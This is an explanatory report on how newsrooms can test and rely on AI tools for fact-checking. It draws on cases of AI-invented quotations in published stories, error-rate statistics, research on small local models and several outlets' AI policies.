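In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used an AI agent to create the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. The Sun-Times admitted that its editorial team hadn't reviewed the section before it was published. The freelancer hadn't checked the list properly either, though looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have revealed the problem.

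A New York Times reporter used an AI tool to research the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre. The tool summarised his views but presented the summary as a quotation. The article then quoted him as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats", a word he had not used in the speech. In a correction more than two weeks after publication, the paper acknowledged that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. An editor who knew Canadian politics might have found the quotation convincing because it matched Poilievre's general position, and only comparing it with the speech would have exposed the error.

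Ars Technica, a technology news site, published invented quotations after Benj Edwards, a reporter who covers AI, lost track of which words in his notes were real. He had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. When the tool refused, he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his outline. He then wrote the article from the outline without checking the quotations against the post. Edwards knew the risks of AI better than most reporters, but he was ill at the time, and nothing in his notes distinguished the paraphrase from words he had copied himself.

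Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to research his book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026. He marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. The New York Times still found false or misattributed quotations in the book, and Rosenbaum confirmed that AI had invented some of them. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said the quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views. A quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained invented words but kept his meaning, so even an expert on his work might have accepted it.

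Rosenbaum described the fact-checking as very effective but "not a hundred percent". The details of what the fact-checker compared aren't public, so it is uncertain where the checking failed. Kyle Orland, who interviewed Rosenbaum for Ars Technica, suggested that it probably failed partly because fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word. That assumption is usually safe when the author worked from a recording or a book, but AI research tools can turn a paraphrase into a quotation without any sign. Wired, which had published an excerpt from the book, said that its own fact-checkers had verified every quotation in the excerpt.

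## What must a newsroom have in place before it relies on AI verification?

Several invented quotations reached print because nobody compared them with their source, even though some of the writers knew that AI makes things up. A newsroom therefore needs more than a general instruction to be careful. It has to decide in advance what a tool may do, who checks its findings and what happens when the tool finds nothing.

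### A narrow task, a link and a reader

"Check this story" is too vague an instruction to test. The tram reporter could instead ask the tool to compare every date, vehicle number and quotation in the draft with twelve named documents and list the mismatches. An editor can work out the correct list and notice when the tool gets it wrong.

Developers have had to narrow tasks that already looked simple. The Associated Press (AP) supported a tool for local newsrooms that wrote basic stories from police blotters, which are police departments' logs of incidents. The logs varied so much that the project ended up covering three agencies, according to Newstex's *How the AP and the BBC navigate AI in newsrooms*. At Axios, reporters use a tool called Axiomizer to tighten sentences and tidy grammar. Axios editors would also like it to check facts, but in their tests it misses some errors and flags some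 correct statements, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) guide *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). When a tool is limited to a narrow task, people still do everything outside it, and each additional task needs its own test.

Every finding should come with a link to the exact passage it rests on, because a reporter given a link to a 200-page report still has to find the passage. For *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) interviewed 12 journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine, and all of them wanted links to the original posts. The researchers then built TeleFlash, which summarises posts from more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram and links each point to the message behind it. In the pilot, one person appeared in two posts and the tool reported them as two different people. A reporter could find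 this error by opening both posts, but would miss it if they read only the summary.

Links to exact passages can be expensive, because a newsroom may have to buy or build a tool that provides them. *Mapeando los usos y percepciones de la IA*, a study of fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe, found that only seven (36.8%) had developed their own tools. Lack of money and insecure jobs kept the others from doing so.

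Someone also has to open the passage, which reviewers often don't do. In the TeleFlash pilot, only 11 of more than 30 invited journalists joined, and those who looked at the summaries often did nothing further. A newsroom can make this step harder to skip by requiring reporters to copy the supporting sentence from the original document into their notes, next to the claim. This takes perhaps two minutes per claim, and it would have exposed the invented quotations in the New York Times and Ars Technica articles, because the original texts contained no such sentences.

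### A record and a named editor

The newsroom also needs a record of each check, including the question, the documents supplied, the answer, the date, the name and version of the model, and the name of the person who opened the links. If an editor later discovers that the tool confuses test logs from different trams, the newsroom can use these records to find the stories that need another look, instead of rechecking every story.

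A record helps people find errors but doesn't prevent them. Steven Rosenbaum marked the AI-derived claims in his notes, but false quotations still got into his book. Records are also a risk because they may contain a source's name or an accusation that turned out to be false. The newsroom should protect and delete them under the same rules as reporters' notes.

A named editor has to answer for the result. Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules* includes this in its checklist for managers. Bloomberg News holds every journalist responsible for every word they publish. Reuters has a committee, chaired by its editor in chief, that meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards. Jane Barrett, Reuters' head of product, told CJR that the agency can always hit a "kill switch" if something goes wrong.

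A newsroom needs both kinds of responsibility, because a committee can't open the links in every article and a reporter working on one story can't tell that a tool has become less accurate across fifty stories. The editor in charge must also have the authority to suspend a tool that colleagues like, and enough time to examine its errors. Without that authority and time, the editor would be blamed for errors but could do little to prevent them. At a small newspaper, this oversight may take the only editor several hours a month.

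### Accusations, anonymous sources and empty searches

The Wisconsin State Journal fired a reporter after her story about a local development included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had made up. A search for other articles about the owner might have found nothing, which is normal for a small business. Trying to call or visit the business would probably have revealed the problem.

Accusations and claims from anonymous sources therefore need confirmation from outside the AI system. AI may help the reporter find the engineer who ran the brake test or the log that recorded it, but the confirmation has to come from the engineer, or from the log once the reporter has read it and established that it is genuine. A second chatbot doesn't count, because it may share the first one's errors or rely on the same web page. This is the most demanding condition, because it takes days of calls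 and records requests, and some true stories will be delayed or never published.

A newsroom also needs a rule for when the AI tool finds nothing about a claim. A sensible rule would leave the claim unverified and have the reporter note where the tool searched and which record or person could settle the question. The reporter should drop the lead because of an empty search only if the event would almost certainly have left public evidence, as an airliner crash would. This rule keeps more leads open, including some false ones. It also depends on the tool reporting that it found nothing, which some tools do much more reliably than others.

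### Testing a tool on the newsroom's own stories

Newsrooms have little research to help them choose a tool. In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, an October briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, Dungee (2026) notes that researchers have studied many uses of AI in journalism but have paid little attention to how to evaluate the tools. Amy Mitchell, the centre's director, writes in the briefing that no single set of measures suits every use, and she advises newsrooms to begin with the problem they want to solve. Her open questions include how effective human review is and how to adjust an evaluation when a model changes.

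Many journalists compare chatbots by trying a few questions and seeing which answers they like. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, says in CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* that this reveals only which style they prefer. AI companies' benchmarks rarely measure what matters in a newsroom either, as Jaźwińska points out in *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*. Journalists and academics have begun to develop shared tests, and Soma teaches journalists to build their own in *From Vibes to Scores*. A shared test can help a newsroom narrow its choice of tools, but it won't cover local details such as the transit agency's abbreviations or the way the police write reports.

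The best material for an in-house test is past stories that needed a correction, because the newsroom already knows which claim was false and what evidence showed it. The tester should use the uncorrected text and stop the tool from searching the web, or limit it to pages from before the story was published. Otherwise the tool may find the correction.

To test how the tool handles leads, the newsroom can give it only what the reporter had on the first day of an old investigation. For many of the claims at that stage, the right answer will be that there isn't enough evidence. The newsroom should mark the tool down for guessing, even when the guess is correct, because the reporter couldn't have published a guess.

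Corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so the newsroom also needs to test the tool on planted errors. A colleague can change a date, assign a failed test to the wrong tram, remove "according to", alter a word in a quotation or turn a proposal into a decision. The person who grades the answers should not know which model or prompt produced them. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the newsroom should record the results for each separately. The test also needs plenty of true claims, including surprising ones, to measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

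In this invented example, a newsroom has tested a tool on 300 false claims and 600 true ones:

| Subject and language | False claims missed | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and council, English | 6 of 150 (4%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Courts and police, English | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| All subjects, Spanish | 14 of 50 (28%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Total | 30 of 300 (10%) | 57 of 600 (9.5%) |

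Overall accuracy is 90%, but the tool misses more than a quarter of the false claims in Spanish. The editor could approve it for English transport stories but not for Spanish ones. The Spanish result is based on only 50 claims, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 42%, but even the lower figure is much worse than the result for transport.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a better tool catches all 300 false claims. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be

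0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. So 300 trials without an error still allow a true error rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, after n trials without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. It is about 10% after 30 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

When a newsroom measures how often an AI tool misses false claims, only the false claims in the test count. If it tests the tool on 300 claims from old articles and just 15 are false, the tool could get all 300 right and still have a miss rate as high as about 18%.

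The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future work. Thirty errors planted in one article about one agency give much less information than thirty planted in separate stories. A perfect score on transport claims is very weak evidence of accuracy in checking claims about a murder trial.

If each article has ten false claims before checking, as in the earlier example, a tool with a 1% miss rate would still let through about one false claim for every ten articles. That would be excellent for dates and job titles, but a newsroom would still want to check an accusation of a cover-up by other means.

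Preparing and grading the 900 claims would take 60 hours at four minutes each. A small newspaper could start with 60 false claims, for which a perfect score would put the upper limit at about 5%. It could then add each real error that the tool misses. Newsrooms could also share the work. dpa's *FACTory*, a project with fact-checking teams from five countries, is testing AI-assisted workflows until June 2027 and plans to publish a playbook. Newsrooms that share test questions should keep them off the open web, where developers might collect them as training text.

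### Retesting when the model changes

A newsroom should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the newsroom changes the prompt or the document collection. Even a newer model can be worse at a particular task. Repeating the test takes much less work than running it the first time, because the answers are already known and a person mainly has to look at the results that differ.

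Those differences also help show whether the new model is better. Suppose the old model missed 30 of 300 false claims and the new one misses 24. The new model catches 12 claims that the old one missed, but misses 6 that the old one caught. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The newsroom should also check the six new misses for a pattern, since they could all involve quotations.

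Some providers update a product without changing its name. A newsroom could detect a large change by running 20 or 30 test claims every week, but that is too few to detect a small one. Running each claim several times would also reveal inconsistent answers.

### What leaves the building

The tram caller could lose their job if the agency identified them, so the reporter has to be careful about what they give to an AI service. Using a cloud service sends the question and any uploaded files, including their metadata, to another company's servers. If the tool searches the web, a search company may also receive its queries. A query about an engineer, a tram and a hidden brake test on 12 March would reveal the investigation even without a name.

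The contract and settings determine how long the provider keeps this material, who can read it and whether it may be used for training. A court might order the provider to hand over anything it has kept.

OPB, an American public broadcaster, doesn't put unpublished reporting or sensitive source material into public AI systems. The ban includes interview transcripts, reporters' notes and off-the-record conversations. Under this rule, the tram reporter could ask a public chatbot how engineers test brakes but couldn't upload the memo.

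Other newsrooms rely more on contracts. The Wall Street Journal explains to its staff why they must use business versions of AI tools. One news organisation told the Lenfest Institute, which funds journalism projects, that its lawyers read a tool's terms of service before any experiment begins. Media Helping Media advises newsrooms to get a contract that bars the vendor from training models on their stories, leaked material or confidential reporting. Such a contract limits what the vendor may do with a document, but the vendor still has it, so when a source is in serious danger, it is safer to keep the document on a computer the newsroom controls.

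### Small models on a newsroom computer

In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested whether a newsroom could search sensitive documents without a cloud service. They ran three small models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, has about 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At the common precision of 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 28 GB, more than the laptop's memory. They used 4-bit versions of the models, which reduces Qwen to about 7 GB.

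Their system works in five stages:

1. The model reads the openings of the documents and outlines the main topics.
2. It plans five to seven separate searches, each with its own goals and queries.
3. It carries out each search on the laptop and writes a report with citations and open questions.
4. A model scores each report for relevance and coverage, and only reports that pass go further.
5. The model combines those reports into a summary.

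Each citation contains a short code computed from a passage in the document collection, so a reporter can trace a claim to the exact text. The system also saves its plans, reports and model versions, which gives the newsroom most of the record it needs. A full run usually took two to three hours.

The researchers used two collections. One held 64 articles and reports about AI's effects on the environment. The other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, including legal filings, permits and letters. The researchers checked the search reports claim by claim and scored each hallucination as minor (1 point), major (2) or critical (3). The table gives the average total per report:

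| Model and collection | Claims supported by a cited passage | Hallucination points per report | Citations to passages that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B, golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

Google's Gemma could not process the golf course collection because the laptop ran out of memory.

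The citation results are impressive for a laptop, but they make the reports look more reliable than they were. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, never cited a passage that didn't exist, yet its reports on the environment averaged 22.5 hallucination points. That means at least seven or eight hallucinations per report, even if every one was critical. A newsroom that checked only whether the citations were real would have rated GPT-OSS as perfect. Gemma also hallucinated, even though all its claims had support, so the support rate apparently leaves out some of the hallucinated claims.

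GPT-OSS did far better on the documents about the golf course than on those about AI and the environment. The researchers suggest that it had learned a lot about AI and the environment in training and mixed this with what it found, because it often referred to documents that had not come up in its searches. This explanation is plausible, but two collections and a few runs are not enough to establish it. If it is right, a chatbot without documents is weakest on obscure subjects, while a tool that searches documents may also be unreliable on well-known ones. The newsroom's test should therefore include both obscure and well-known subjects.

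Combining the reports created further problems. The fourth stage scores relevance and coverage but doesn't check whether claims are true, so errors passed unchanged into the final summary. Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation while summarising the golf course reports. A reporter using such a system should work from the separate search reports and their passages, and use the final summary only to find material in them.

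The system also focused on building plans and permits in the golf course collection and missed other material that might have been valuable. But Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported when a search had found no relevant documents, and GPT-OSS listed the searches it had tried. A newsroom's rule for empty searches requires this kind of reporting.

Hagar and colleagues show that a small investigative team can search confidential files on a laptop it may already own, though they warn that small models can give different results from one run to the next. Newsrooms can now choose newer models than those in the study. The team will need someone who can install and maintain the software. The laptop must also be secure, because keeping files off a cloud service does little to protect them if someone steals the computer.

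### What newsrooms' own rules permit

Under rules AP revised in July 2026, its journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries and help with headlines, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AI can't replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review every output. It is unclear whether a fact-checker may use AI to find evidence while still making every judgement personally.

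AP's 2023 rules classed AI output as "unvetted source material", according to Gizmodo's *AP Shares Guidelines Prohibiting Staff From Using AI to Write Publishable Content*. The rules also urged staff not to put confidential material into AI tools and told journalists not to use anything whose authenticity was in doubt, as Barrett explained in *Standards around generative AI*. Treating AI output like an unconfirmed tip is still a good rule because reporters already know how to handle such tips.

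The *AI Policy* of FāVS News, a small outlet, lists fact-checking among the tasks AI may assist with. Its wording closely follows Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025). The template also allows chatbots to publish answers that no human has reviewed, if the chatbots have clear safeguards and editors monitor them, whereas Bloomberg publishes nothing without human oversight.

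A study described by the European Journalism Observatory found that the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations similarly stress human oversight, accountability and transparency, and often prohibit the automated production of content. The researchers found no fundamental conflict between these guidelines and what fact-checkers said they did.

| Organisation | What AI may do | What people must do | What remains unclear |
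|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Help with early research, translation, transcription and summaries | Verify sources, check facts and review every output | Whether AI may assist with a fact-check |
| Bloomberg | Analyse large datasets, speed up research and do routine tasks | Write the stories and oversee everything before publication | How closely to check research results |
| Reuters | Tasks for which the committee has approved a tool | Take AI training every year and review the tools monthly | What error rate is acceptable |
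| FāVS News | Assist with fact-checking, summaries and transcription | Take responsibility for everything and keep private information out of AI tools | What to do when staff can't verify an AI result |
| 18 fact-checking organisations | Support fact-checkers' work | Oversee the work and, in many cases, produce the content | How to test a tool |

Newsrooms' internal rules may be more detailed than their published ones. Still, none of the people interviewed for CJR's guide mentions an acceptable miss rate or a procedure for searches that return nothing.

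A rule such as "open the linked passage before using the claim" doesn't depend on the AI model, and it is much easier to follow than a principle such as "ensure human oversight". Lists of approved models do go out of date quickly, and some newsroom leaders think detailed rules of any kind are a mistake. Tav Klitgaard, who heads the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that principles last longer than rules and recommendations about particular models. He also doubts that anyone at Zetland ever looks at its policy. The Wall Street Journal aims to review its rules every six months or after a big change in the technology. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its voluntary ethics code for the first time since 2014, with AI as a main reason, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

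### Legal responsibility and disclosure

A newspaper that falsely accuses a transit manager of hiding a failed test can't expect to escape responsibility by blaming its software, though the law varies by country. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan requires public officials who sue for libel to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. In England, a newspaper that defends an accusation as true has to prove that it is substantially true, and a chatbot's verdict would be very poor evidence of that.

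In such a case, the record of AI checks could help the manager if it shows that the tool flagged the accusation and the reporter ignored the warning, or help the newspaper if it shows that the reporter read the test log, spoke to two engineers and gave the manager a chance to respond. A newsroom should ask its lawyer before deciding what to record and how long to keep it.

Newsrooms also have to decide what to tell readers about their use of AI. Bloomberg labels significant uses, and Poynter's template promises an explanation when AI plays a major role in a story. Cynthia Tu of Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, told CJR that readers reacted more negatively when the outlet mentioned AI without explaining how and why it had used it. Martin Schori, formerly of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, thinks most readers care less about the tools than about whether a journalist makes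 the important decisions. These are two people's impressions, but they are consistent. For the tram story, it would be much more useful to tell readers that software searched 4,000 pages of agency records and that reporters read every passage the article relies on than to write only "we used AI."

A newsroom probably doesn't need to add a note about routine uses of AI to every story. *Transparency in AI usage within fact-checking platforms in Spain* notes that Full Fact describes its AI and the team that develops it on dedicated web pages. A newsroom can do the same and add a note to a story when AI played a large part in an important finding.

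### How far to rely on AI for each task

The table applies to a newsroom that has tested the tool on similar material and met the conditions above. Confidential documents should stay on the newsroom's own equipment for all of these tasks.

| Task | How far to rely on AI | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find relevant passages in a large collection | Heavily for finding material, but not for showing that it doesn't exist | Read each passage and search separately before writing that the files contain nothing |
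| Transcribe or translate | Heavily for getting an overview | Check every quotation against the recording, or with someone who knows the language |
| Compare names, dates and quotations with supplied documents | As an extra check | Check the flagged items and all the central claims |
| Find earlier coverage or published fact-checks | As a good starting point | Open the articles and find out what their sources were |
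| Find an older copy of a picture | Heavily when it finds a clear match | Confirm the match and its date, and keep investigating if there is none |
| Summarise a long document | For deciding what to read | Read the parts that the story uses |
| Detect AI-generated pictures or sound | A watermark is strong evidence of AI use, while other scores are only hints | Trace the original file and contact the person who made it |
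| Judge a new claim that nobody has reported | For questions to ask and records to request | Find evidence from people and documents |
| Confirm an anonymous source's identity | For background research that doesn't expose the source | Meet the source, see proof of employment and test their knowledge |
| Confirm an accusation against a named person | Not at all | Obtain independent evidence, ask for a response and take legal advice |
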